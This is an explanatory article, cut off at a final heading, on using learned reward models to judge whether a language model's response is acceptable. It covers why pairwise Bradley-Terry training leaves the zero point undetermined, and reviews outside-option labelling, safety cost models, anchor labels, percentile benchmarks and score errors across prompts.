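# Using a learned reward model to decide whether a response is acceptable

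## What a reward model's score says and does not say

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it, usually on human judgements, to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. They use the scores to train language models, filter data, and choose among several responses to the same prompt. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to produce responses that score highly.

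Some systems also accept a response if its score is above zero and reject it otherwise. We call this the sign rule. Their operators may then count the acceptances and rejections to estimate how reliable the language model is. The sign rule works only if zero is the point at which a response becomes just good enough. A reward model trained in the usual way has no such point because of the data it learns from.

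### From comparisons to scores

The language model that writes the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses, so it can respond differently to the same prompt.

Developers mostly train reward models on comparisons between answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source. The human preferred GPT-4's answer. The training record consists of the prompt, the two answers and which answer the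 human preferred.

Larger collections work the same way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The reward model was a language model whose last layer was replaced with one that outputs a single number.

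A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the choices to the scores. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to one prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that the first is chosen over the second. This probability is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if the first leads by 1, and about 88% if it leads by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). A pair adds 0.31 to the sum being averaged if the winner leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1.

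The meaning of the 73% depends on where the randomness comes from. One derivation of the formula, in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), assumes that each response has a fixed value, each labeller judges it with a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, the 73% is the chance that a randomly drawn labeller prefers A. The paper also points out that a typical response appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to infer its score from features of the text rather than from a long record of wins and losses.

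### The constant that comparisons leave open

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Add any constant c to both and it cancels:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B).

Adding a constant to every score changes neither the predicted preferences nor the training loss. The constant can also differ between prompts, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and shows that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not determine the constant. Statisticians have long handled this problem by imposing a constraint on the scores, as *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains.

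Take the two answers about the South African president and suppose, with invented scores, that the reward model puts the Ramaphosa answer 1 ahead.

| Score of Ramaphosa answer | Score of Zuma answer | Predicted preference for Ramaphosa answer | Verdict under the sign rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 73% | Accept both |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 73% | Accept the first, reject the second |
| −1 | −2 | 73% | Reject both |

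All three rows fit the human's choice equally well, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer the middle row, even though its verdict is the sensible one.

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so developers can choose where to put zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting a running mean. These choices suit training. Under the first, a positive score means "better than the average human demonstration", and under the second it means "better than the recent average", which can be true of a bad response if the policy is weak. A single correction for the whole dataset also doesn't remove the separate constant that training gave each prompt's scores.

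In practice, though, those constants can carry information about which prompts received better answers. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% with the highest scores. Across six reward models, the kept responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. *Poolwise* then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This didn't change the ranking within any prompt, but selecting by the adjusted scores lowered the average rating of the kept responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The loss was largest for a model trained only on pairwise preferences. The constants are presumably informative because one network scores every prompt, so they cannot vary freely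 from prompt to prompt.

This qualification is valid, but it does not justify the sign rule. The experiment kept a fixed share of the pool by rank, so adding 5 points to every score would have left the selection unchanged, even though it could have greatly changed the number of responses scoring above zero.

### Better than the alternative, and good enough

A pairwise comparison records only which response was preferred, whether both were good or both were useless. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, therefore argue that a reward model trained on pairs can rank responses but cannot determine whether any of them is acceptable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, likewise object that scores from the standard reward model design give no trusted threshold for acceptance.

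The logistic function converts a lead of 2 over another response into an 88% probability of being preferred to that response. Applying the function to a single score of 2 does not give the probability that the response is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single score needs a separate calibration step before anyone can use it as a probability of being correct.

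One remedy is to specify which response the score is measured against. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, count a response as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference, and subtract the reference's score so that the reference scores zero. For harmlessness, their reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". No stock reply would work for helpfulness, so they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the policy and used the 85th percentile of the scores. This gives zero a definite meaning, but for helpfulness the threshold depends on the policy, and about 15% of the policy's own responses score above it however good or bad they are. Rho and Lee instead offer labellers an outside option, "none of these responses is good enough".

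The gap between better and good enough matters most where a system picks a winner. The common procedure is best-of-N:

1. The policy generates N responses to the prompt, independently of one another.
2. The reward model scores each response.
3. The system returns the response with the highest score.

Best-of-N does not need scores with a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to all N scores leaves the same response in first place. A reward model trained on pairs is therefore a reasonable tool for it. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that using more candidates raises the winner's expected score, with diminishing returns, and takes more computation.

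But the procedure always returns a response, even when none is acceptable. Suppose the policy answers the question about the president with "Jacob Zuma", "Thabo Mbeki", "Nelson Mandela" and a paragraph about Pretoria. One of the four will have the highest score, perhaps because it names a recent president, and the user will see it. This can happen often on a hard prompt, meaning one for which the policy rarely produces an acceptable response. If 5% of the policy's responses to a prompt are acceptable, eight independent attempts will contain no acceptable response about 66% of the time (0.95 to the eighth power). Even a flawless ranking then returns the least bad of eight unacceptable responses. Rho and Lee suggest that it would be better for a customer-service chatbot to detect that no candidate is acceptable and pass the query to a human. This requires judging whether the top-ranked response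 is acceptable, as well as ranking the candidates.

### What "acceptable" can mean

Whether a verdict on a response is correct depends on what "acceptable" means, and people use the word for different standards. It can mean that the labeller who happened to see the response would accept it, or that most labellers would. For some tasks, it means that the response passes an objective check, such as a set of tests for code or a program that counts the words in a summary.

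One labeller may disagree with the majority. In the InstructGPT project, the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a second group, who had produced none of it, agreed about 77% of the time. Rho and Lee therefore distinguish the ideal label from an individual labeller's choice. They define the ideal label by the true reward, R, which is the score a response would get from the human standard that the reward model is supposed to learn. They treat this standard as the average preference across a population of labellers, and in their model R is above zero when most labellers would rather accept the response than reject it. Nobody observes R directly, so they use an individual labeller's recorded choice in its place when they evaluate the reward model. The score that the trained reward model gives is the estimated reward, R-hat.

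Majority approval can differ from the result of an objective check. A fluent answer with an invented date may please most readers who do not look the date up. For this sort of reason, Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness separately from preference, using a benchmark of factual questions and a count of made-up information. They also told labellers to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, so the same people could accept a response under one set of instructions and reject it under the other. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also keep their criteria separate, using human ratings for HelpSteer and an automatic compliance checker for IFEval, a benchmark of prompts with instructions that a program can verify.

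Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of at most 100 words, and the response is clear and accurate but 130 words long. Seven in ten labellers would accept it. The reward model gives it a score of 0.8, so the sign rule accepts it. That verdict is correct if the standard is the majority's judgement, wrong if the standard is the word limit, and has a 30% chance of being wrong if the standard is the judgement of one labeller drawn at random. Whether a verdict is an error depends on the standard, so an error rate means little unless whoever reports it says which standard applies.

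### The four outcomes of a verdict

With a standard chosen, every verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Reward model accepts (R-hat above zero) | Reward model rejects (R-hat zero or below) |
|---|---|---|
| **Response is acceptable** | True acceptance | False rejection |
| **Response is unacceptable** | False acceptance | True rejection |

The false-acceptance rate, f, is the share of unacceptable responses that the reward model accepts. Statisticians call it the false positive rate, or one minus specificity. The true-acceptance rate, t, also known as sensitivity or recall, is the share of acceptable responses that the reward model accepts. It wrongly rejects the remaining 1 − t. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are acceptable.

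Suppose the policy writes 1,000 responses, of which most labellers would accept 600. The reward model accepts 540 of these 600 and also 80 of the other 400. The true-acceptance rate t is 540/600, or 90%, and the false-acceptance rate f is 80/400, or 20%. Precision is 540/620, about 87%. Rho and Lee recommend watching precision and the false-acceptance rate if the system is meant to keep bad responses away from users. The true-acceptance rate matters more if the system is meant to save time by stopping at the first adequate response.

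All three figures change if the standard of acceptability changes, even though the reward model's scores stay the same. Suppose 60 of the 540 true acceptances break a word limit that the labellers overlooked, and the operator now makes the limit a condition of acceptability. Those 60 responses become false acceptances. The true-acceptance rate hardly changes, at 480/540 (89%), but f rises to 140/460 (about 30%) and precision falls to 480/620 (about 77%).

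## How a score of zero is made to mean "just acceptable"

Raising or lowering all the scores for a prompt by the same amount doesn't change how well they fit comparisons between responses. To make zero mean "just acceptable", developers therefore have to measure each response against something that doesn't shift with the scores, such as a labeller's willingness to reject every response, a safety rule or a benchmark score.

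More detailed comparisons do not establish which score means "just acceptable". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on graded judgements such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Their method learns the boundaries between the grades from the data and predicts the grade to within one step about 85% of the time. But the boundaries apply to the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 5 to both scores does not change the predicted grade.

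The methods below fix zero in four ways, and zero means something different in each.

| What developers add | What zero then means |
|---|---|
| Labellers may reject all the responses | Half of labellers would accept the response if they saw it alone |
| A safe or unsafe label for each response | A labeller is as likely to call the response unsafe as safe |
| Labels for whether each response clears two quality thresholds | Depends on where the developer puts the thresholds |
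| A benchmark taken from the policy's own scores, which the developer subtracts | The response matches one of the policy's best |

### Letting labellers reject everything

In Rho and Lee's labelling task, a labeller sees a prompt with one or more responses from the policy, and either chooses the best response or rejects them all by choosing the outside option. Each record contains the prompt, the responses and the choice.

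They model this choice with a method that the economist Daniel McFadden developed for studying how people choose between alternatives. Each option, including the outside option, has a utility for the labeller, which is a fixed value plus a random error. The labeller chooses the option with the highest utility. Rho and Lee assume that the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. They use it because it leads to a simple formula, called the multinomial logit. For J responses with true rewards R₁ to R_J,

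P(labeller chooses response i) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J))

P(labeller rejects all) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J)).

Here Rᵢ is the value of response i minus the value of rejecting everything. The outside option therefore scores zero, and the 1 in the denominator is exp(0).

Rho and Lee use C(x) for the value of rejecting every response to prompt x, and call it the rejection threshold. It can differ between prompts because people tolerate more errors in some tasks than in others. The threshold is high for a factual question that demands precision and lower for a creative prompt, where small errors matter less. The reward model directly learns R, the difference between a response's value and C(x), without estimating C(x) separately. A score of 1 therefore always means 1 above the threshold for that prompt.

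Dividing the first formula by the second and taking logarithms gives

Rᵢ = log P(labeller chooses response i) − log P(labeller rejects all).

The score is thus the log-odds of choosing the response over rejecting everything. If the labeller sees only one response, the probability of accepting it is σ(R), where σ is the logistic function from the previous section. A response that scores zero therefore has a 50% chance of being accepted.

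Training works as it does for comparisons, except that each record adds this amount to the loss:

log(1 + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R_J)) − R(chosen option),

where R(chosen option) is zero if the labeller rejected everything.

The two answers about the South African president show how this fixes the constant. With comparisons alone, three pairs of invented scores fitted the data equally well. The table below gives the choices the formula predicts for each pair if 1,000 labellers can also reject both answers.

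| Scores (Ramaphosa answer, Zuma answer) | Choose Ramaphosa answer | Choose Zuma answer | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 665 | 245 | 90 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 507 | 186 | 307 |
| −1 and −2 | 245 | 90 | 665 |

In every row, 73% of the labellers who choose an answer choose the Ramaphosa answer, but the number who reject both varies. If 307 labellers reject both, only the middle row fits, because log(507/307) is 0.5 and log(186/307) is −0.5. The sign rule then accepts the Ramaphosa answer and rejects the other.

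This makes zero a fairly low threshold. A response with a score of 0.1 passes the sign rule, although 48% of labellers would reject it if they saw it alone. An operator who wants responses that 90% of labellers would accept needs a threshold of about 2.2, the logarithm of 90/10.

For zero to mean "just acceptable", developers must also keep rejections in their true proportion in the training data. Engineers often rebalance a dataset when one kind of label is rare, but Rho and Lee warn against doing that here. Suppose each record has two responses, and labellers reject both in 10% of records and choose each response in 45%. A developer then resamples the records until all three outcomes are equally common. By Rho and Lee's formula for the resulting bias, every score falls by log(45/10), or about 1.5. A response that should score 1, which 73% of labellers would accept, now scores −0.5, and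 the sign rule rejects it. The ranking of responses stays the same, so a test of ranking accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Rho and Lee tested the method with a sentiment classifier in place of human labellers. Their policy continued the openings of film reviews. If the classifier gave a text probability p of being positive, its true reward was 2(p − 0.5), which runs from −1 to 1. The outside option scored zero on every prompt. They added Gumbel noise to the scores of two continuations and the outside option, and recorded the highest as the choice. Because the data were generated to satisfy the method's assumptions, with the same rejection threshold for every prompt, the experiment can't show whether people's rejections follow the formula or whether a reward model can learn a threshold that varies between prompts.

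### When the responses resemble each other

The multinomial logit implies what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options stays the same whatever other options the labeller sees. Adding a response therefore reduces the probabilities of choosing the outside option and each of the other responses by the same proportion.

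People's choices may not follow this formula when two responses are alike. Suppose a labeller sees only the Ramaphosa answer, with its score of 0.5. The formula gives a 62% chance of acceptance and a 38% chance of rejection. If the labeller also sees an equally scored answer that says the same thing in slightly different words, the predicted chance of rejection falls to 23%. But a labeller who rejected the first answer because it cited no source will reject the second for the same reason, so the true share of rejections should stay near 38%.

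This changes what a score of zero means. Suppose the training data contain many pairs of near-duplicate answers, and for each pair 38% of labellers reject both answers while 31% choose each one. The best-fitting score is then log(31/38), or about −0.2, so the sign rule rejects an answer that 62% of labellers would accept. Duplicates lower the score by log 2, about 0.7, when labellers see two at a time, and by log 4, about 1.4, when they see four. These figures come from applying the formula to invented shares, but near-duplicates are a realistic concern because all the responses come from the same policy answering the same prompt.

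Rho and Lee consider the assumption a tolerable approximation in their setting, but say that tasks with correlated alternatives would need a richer model of the errors. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) reports a larger effect in a simulation where most of the artificial labellers preferred GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred response in about 70% of test cases, but one trained on choices among four responses did worse than random guessing and tended to score GPT-3.5's responses higher.

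Developers could keep duplicates from affecting the zero point by showing some responses alone, with a choice to accept or reject each one. The formula works for a single response, and they could still use pairs to learn the ranking.

### What happened to real "neither" votes

Some human preference datasets already contain a form of the outside option. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) asked annotators which of two responses was better, and by how much, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". Annotators could not call the responses equally good, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences. But they could choose "Neither response is valid", which the researchers coded as −100.

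The researchers then excluded these "neither" votes. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and fewer than 10% of pairs had under three usable judgements because annotators had skipped the task or chosen "neither". The researchers excluded only individual votes, so a pair that one annotator called invalid could stay in the dataset as an ordinary comparison if the others picked a winner. The finished dataset had 7,118 pairs. The annotators had also rated each response separately on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, but a developer who used those ratings to set the zero point would have to decide which rating counts as just acceptable.

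This was reasonable for training a reward model to rank, but it removed the only votes in the comparisons that could have set the zero point. Rho and Lee criticise it for treating those votes as data to be cleaned out. Putting the outside option back into the loss afterwards would not help, because with no rejections left in the data, raising every score always makes the recorded choices more probable, so the scores would rise without limit.

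Keeping the "neither" votes would not have produced Rho and Lee's zero either, because the guidelines reserved "neither" for responses "so bad that trying to identify a winner is pointless". An annotator might find two responses unacceptable and still easily tell which was better. A reward model trained on these votes would therefore put zero below "good enough", and the sign rule would accept some responses that aren't good enough.

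*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and can vote "Tie (both bad)". The method adds an imaginary "bad" model with a score of zero. Its formula makes a "both bad" vote more likely when the two real models have lower scores, so these votes determine how far the real models score above the imaginary one. The scores describe language models rather than single responses. A positive score is a weak recommendation because zero stands for a bad model, not a barely adequate one.

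### Labelling each response as safe or unsafe

With the outside option, a labeller makes only one choice per set of responses. If they pick the Ramaphosa answer, we don't learn whether the Zuma answer was also acceptable. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by collecting a separate label for every response.

Their crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers used the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels to train a "cost model", which works like a reward model but gives higher numbers to more harmful responses. A positive cost means the response is unsafe, so a system that uses the model to screen responses accepts those with a cost below zero.

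Write C for the cost of a response, and s for its label, with s = +1 for harmful and s = −1 for harmless. The loss for a pair has two parts:

−log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful))

−log σ(s₁ × C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ × C(less harmful)).

The upper line is the usual loss for comparisons, in which a constant added to every cost cancels out. The lower line contains each cost on its own, so adding a constant changes the loss.

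One of the paper's examples is the question "How to become a serial killer". One response answers in full, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. Suppose the cost model gives them costs of 1.2 and −0.8. The comparison adds 0.13 to the loss, and the two labels add 0.63. If both costs rise by 2, the comparison still adds 0.13, but the refusal now has a cost of 1.2 despite its harmless label. The labels then add 1.50, so training will move the costs back down.

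Dai and colleagues explain the lower line by imagining a response that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Labelling a response harmful then counts as judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, and labelling it harmless counts as judging it less harmful. Nobody has to write the imaginary response, because only its cost enters the loss. The outside option is likewise an alternative with no text and a score of zero.

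The approach assumes that a worker who ticks boxes for 14 kinds of harm behaves like one who compares the response with a borderline case, and that a difference of 1 in cost matters equally in both tasks. The approach does not depend on which other responses the worker sees, as long as workers label each response independently, even when two are nearly identical.

The cost model's zero covers only safety, so a harmless but unhelpful response, such as a polite refusal to name the South African president, would have a negative cost and pass. The separate reward model for helpfulness was trained on comparisons alone, so its zero is still arbitrary. Dai and colleagues needed a fixed zero only for cost, because they then trained the policy to keep its average cost below a limit. A developer could use the same two-part loss for a general label such as "good enough to send", with the signs reversed.

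### Anchor labels at two levels of quality

A score of zero can arise because every labeller finds a response borderline, or because half find it excellent and half find it terrible. A single number does not separate these cases. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, therefore train a reward model to give each response a mean, r, and a spread, s. They assume that the utility of a response follows a normal distribution with that mean and spread. The probability that someone prefers A to B is then

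Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which plays the part that σ plays in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Comparisons now leave both the zero point and the scale undetermined. Adding a constant to every mean still changes nothing. Multiplying all the means and spreads by the same positive number also changes nothing, because that number cancels in the fraction.

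Fang and colleagues close both gaps with anchor labels. An anchor label records whether the utility of a single response reaches a fixed threshold τ, which happens with probability Φ((r − τ)/s), where r is the mean utility and s is its spread. One threshold isn't enough to find both r and s. If 84% of judgements put a response above a threshold of 0, then r must equal s, but s could be any positive number. Adding judgements against a second threshold, at 2, determines both values.

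| Mean r | Spread s | Share above 0 | Share above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 84% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 84% | 69% |

Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the shares above the lower threshold τ₁ and the upper threshold τ₂. The spread is then s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂), and the mean is r = τ₁ + s × z₁. With thresholds of 0 and 2 and shares of 84% and 50%, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the spread and the mean are both 2.

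The sign rule needs only one anchor, at "just acceptable", because the mean is above 0 in every row of the table. The second anchor matters for measuring how divided the judgements are, or how far a response is above the threshold. In the outside-option model, one anchor fixes the whole scale because the spread of the errors is set in advance.

For training, the two thresholds sort responses into three bands, which might correspond to bad, normal and good. The loss is the comparison loss plus a penalty, weighted by λ, for giving low probability to the labelled band. Fang and colleagues set λ to 0.1 when they trained on preference data.

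Their method allows human anchor labels, but existing datasets mostly lack them, so they generated labels automatically, using another reward model and two DeepSeek language models as sources. The language models scored each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including factual correctness and clarity, and the researchers combined these scores into a weighted sum. For each source, they subtracted the average score and put the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. About a quarter of the training responses therefore fall below the lower threshold and about a quarter reach the upper one, however good or bad the responses are overall. Zero lies near the source's average score, so it means "just acceptable" only if the average response happens to be just acceptable.

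The thresholds are also the same for all prompts, unlike C(x) in Rho and Lee's model. If the reward model that supplies the labels learned from comparisons, its scores include an undetermined constant for each prompt, which affects the labels. A mediocre response to a prompt with a high constant could receive the label "good".

The anchors improved ranking. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, had an accuracy of 73.2% on RewardBench without anchors and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. Part of the gain may come from the extra information that a strong outside judge supplies, rather than from a better-defined scale. This accuracy measures how often the model picks the better of two responses, not whether zero is in the right place.

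### A bar set by the policy's own responses

A developer can also give zero a meaning without collecting new labels. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) examines when a system that generates several responses to a prompt should stop. Kalayci and colleagues found that typical scores varied too much between prompts for one fixed threshold to work, so they set each prompt's threshold from the scores of the policy's responses to that prompt.

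Their benchmark, κ, is the 99th percentile of the scores that the reward model gives to the policy's responses. A response with score v then has an "acceptance rate" of

min(1, 2σ(v − κ)).

A response at or above the benchmark has a rate of 1. One that falls short by 1 has a rate of 0.54, and one that falls short by 2 has a rate of 0.24. The prompt's undetermined constant is in both v and κ, so subtracting κ from v removes it. A score of zero then means "as good as the policy's 99th percentile".

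Finding that percentile directly would take many samples, since only about one response in 100 exceeds it. The algorithm instead estimates it by fitting a curve to the responses generated so far that score above the median. In one version, the operator chooses a target rate and the system stops when its best response reaches that target. A target of 0.9 corresponds to a score about 0.2 below the benchmark. For targets of 0.75 and above, this version needed 15% to 35% fewer responses than best-of-N to reach the same acceptance rate.

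Kalayci and colleagues say the rate approximates the probability that a user accepts the response, but the calculation doesn't use any user's judgement. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a response at the benchmark a 50% chance of beating another response with the same score, and the factor of 2 raises this to an acceptance rate of 100%. This design choice makes sense only if a response at the benchmark is good enough.

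On a hard prompt, the policy's 99th-percentile answer may not be acceptable. If the policy hasn't learned who the South African president is, that answer may still name the wrong person, and the formula gives it a rate of 1. On an easy prompt, where almost every answer is correct, about 99% of answers still fall below the bar. This does little harm when deciding whether to keep sampling, because more samples are unlikely to produce a much better answer than the 99th-percentile one. But it makes the bar useless for measuring reliability, because about 1% of any policy's responses exceed it, just as about 15% exceed the 85th-percentile reference from the previous section.

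### Whose standard zero represents

The methods that use human labels also need the labellers to share a standard, or at least to be a fair sample of the people whose standard matters. In Rho and Lee's model, the rejection threshold varies between prompts but not between people. The model treats any difference between labellers as random error, as if each labeller drew a new tolerance for every option.

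Real labellers may be consistently strict or lenient. Suppose a response would score 2 by the standard of a lenient group and −2 by that of a strict group. Shown the response alone, 88% of the lenient group and 12% of the strict group accept it. If the groups are equally large, half of all labellers accept the response and it scores zero, even though hardly anyone finds it borderline. If 70% of the labellers are strict, overall acceptance falls to 35% and the score to about −0.6. The different mix of labellers moves the response from borderline to unacceptable, even though neither group has changed its opinion.

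Annotators disagree even about comparisons. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raw judgements had a Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues raised this to 0.878 by keeping the three most similar judgements of each pair and removing pairs on which annotators were divided. Such filtering gives a reward model cleaner comparisons to learn from. But filtering acceptability labels this way would remove many of the responses on which annotators are split, and those responses show where zero should be.

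Written rules can narrow the differences. For example, the 14 harm categories in Safe RLHF give workers more guidance than a request to reject whatever is not good enough. Anchor labels could show disagreement if several people labelled each response, but in Fang and colleagues' experiments each source gave a response one fixed score, so the labels recorded no disagreement.

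## Errors in the verdict on a single response

Even when zero has a clear meaning, the reward model only estimates where a response falls relative to it. The sign rule gives a wrong verdict whenever the true reward R and the estimated reward R-hat fall on opposite sides of zero. An error in the score may affect one response, all the responses to a prompt, or every response the model scores. The human labels used to test the reward model also contain errors, which makes the model's errors harder to measure.

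### Noise in the score

Suppose R-hat equals R plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The sign rule then accepts a response with a true reward of −0.5 whenever the error is above 0.5, which happens about 16% of the time. The table shows the chance of acceptance for responses with other true rewards and for an error with a larger standard deviation. We calculated these figures ourselves, using invented error sizes.

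| True reward R | Labellers who would accept the response | Chance of false acceptance, error of 0.5 | Chance of false acceptance, error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 48% | 42% | 46% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 16% | 31% |
| −1 | 27% | 2% | 16% |
| −2 | 12% | under 0.01% | 2% |

False acceptances are therefore most common among the responses for which they matter least. The reward model wrongly accepts 42% of responses at −0.1, but almost half of labellers would have accepted such a response anyway.

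The false-acceptance rate f also depends on which responses the policy writes. If half of a policy's unacceptable responses have a true reward of −0.1 and half have −0.5, the reward model with the smaller error has an f of 29%. If half have −0.5 and half have −2, the same reward model has an f of 8%. An operator who measured f on one policy can't assume it holds for another.

Noise that is equally likely to raise or lower a score can still produce far more false acceptances than false rejections. Suppose that, of 1,000 responses to hard prompts, 900 have a true reward of −0.5 and 100 have a true reward of 0.5. The sign rule gets 16% of each group wrong, producing 143 false acceptances and 16 false rejections. Only 84 of the 227 responses it accepts are acceptable, a precision of 37%.

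"Noise" here means error that varies from one response to another, not large changes in score when the same response is scored again. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reworded prompts in three ways and rescored the same responses with seven reward models. The rewording accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variation in scores. When they ran three models on a different type of graphics processor, the new scores had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the old ones. An operator therefore gains little by averaging several scores of the same response, because each score contains the same error.

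### Offsets shared by every response to a prompt

Some errors raise or lower the scores of all the responses to a prompt by the same amount. This can change the verdicts without changing the ranking, as with the two answers about the South African president. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score, can't be used to detect these errors.

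Data with an outside option determine this offset for the prompts in the training set, but the reward model must still predict how strict people would be about a new prompt. If it predicts the same strictness for a question about drug doses as for a request for a poem, it will score every answer to the drug question too high.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski showed that pairwise accuracy can favour the wrong model when scores have to be comparable across prompts. They trained two versions of Qwen3, a family of open language models, on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each. One version learned the average rating for each prompt and how the ratings differed within it. The other learned only the differences. They tested both on 1,123 other prompts.

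At 1.7 billion parameters, the version that learned only the differences had higher pairwise accuracy than the first version, 76.1% against 75.3%. But when the researchers pooled all the responses and kept the 30% with the highest scores, the responses it selected had an average helpfulness rating 0.118 points lower than the first version's, on a scale from 0 to 4. A third version, which learned averages shuffled between prompts, also selected worse responses than the first. The pattern was the same at 0.6 billion parameters. The sign rule also compares scores across prompts, because it applies one threshold to all of them. However, the experiment kept a fixed share of responses, so it doesn't show whether zero was the right threshold for any of the versions.

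The same paper includes a test closer to the sign rule. For each of six publicly available reward models, the researchers found the score threshold that kept 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts. For five of the six models, the same threshold kept 26% to 35% of the responses to the other half, but 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2, a later dataset with different responses and raters.

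This could be the right result if the HelpSteer2 responses were better. In a related test, the researchers fitted a threshold to limit the number of poor responses. For four of the six models, the share of kept responses rated below 2 stayed within five percentage points of its original value. A threshold can therefore work reasonably well on new data, but an operator can't tell whether it does without labelling some of that data.

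Stronger evidence of offsets comes from comparing how scores and human ratings vary. In HelpSteer2, almost none of the variation in human helpfulness ratings lies between prompts, but 34% to 64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores does. Some prompts get high scores for all their responses and others get low scores, without any matching difference in the ratings. The shares were similar for two recent language models that gave ratings from 1 to 5, at 46% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

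Prompt length explains a small part of this. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski divided the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All 17 reward models in this comparison gave lower average scores to responses in the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. The human ratings differed by only 0.05 points, within the margin of error. With one threshold for all prompts, an equally good response would be more likely to fail if its prompt were long.

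The offsets also contain some real information about quality. On HelpSteer, where some prompts received better answers than others, a prompt's average score correlated with its average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. That fits the earlier finding that subtracting each prompt's average score made selection worse. Some formulas weighted the prompt's average and a response's lead over it separately, using weights fitted to human ratings from half of the prompts. On the other half, none clearly improved on the raw scores. The best gained 0.024 rating points, with a confidence interval that included zero. An operator can't count on a simple formula to remove the misleading part of the offset and keep the informative part.

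In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a response's reward score calibrated if it equals the share of the policy's responses that the response beats. They generated 100 responses to each of 10 prompts from a dataset of helpfulness comparisons, and compared each response's score with its rank among the 100. The scores for most of the prompts were far from calibrated, and the size of the gap varied between prompts.

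Ten prompts are a small sample. This kind of calibration also doesn't measure acceptability, because a response can score higher than most of the policy's other responses and still be useless. Balashankar and colleagues replace each score with its rank before training the policy. This removes the offset, but also any information about whether the prompt received good answers.

### The shift from rebalanced training data

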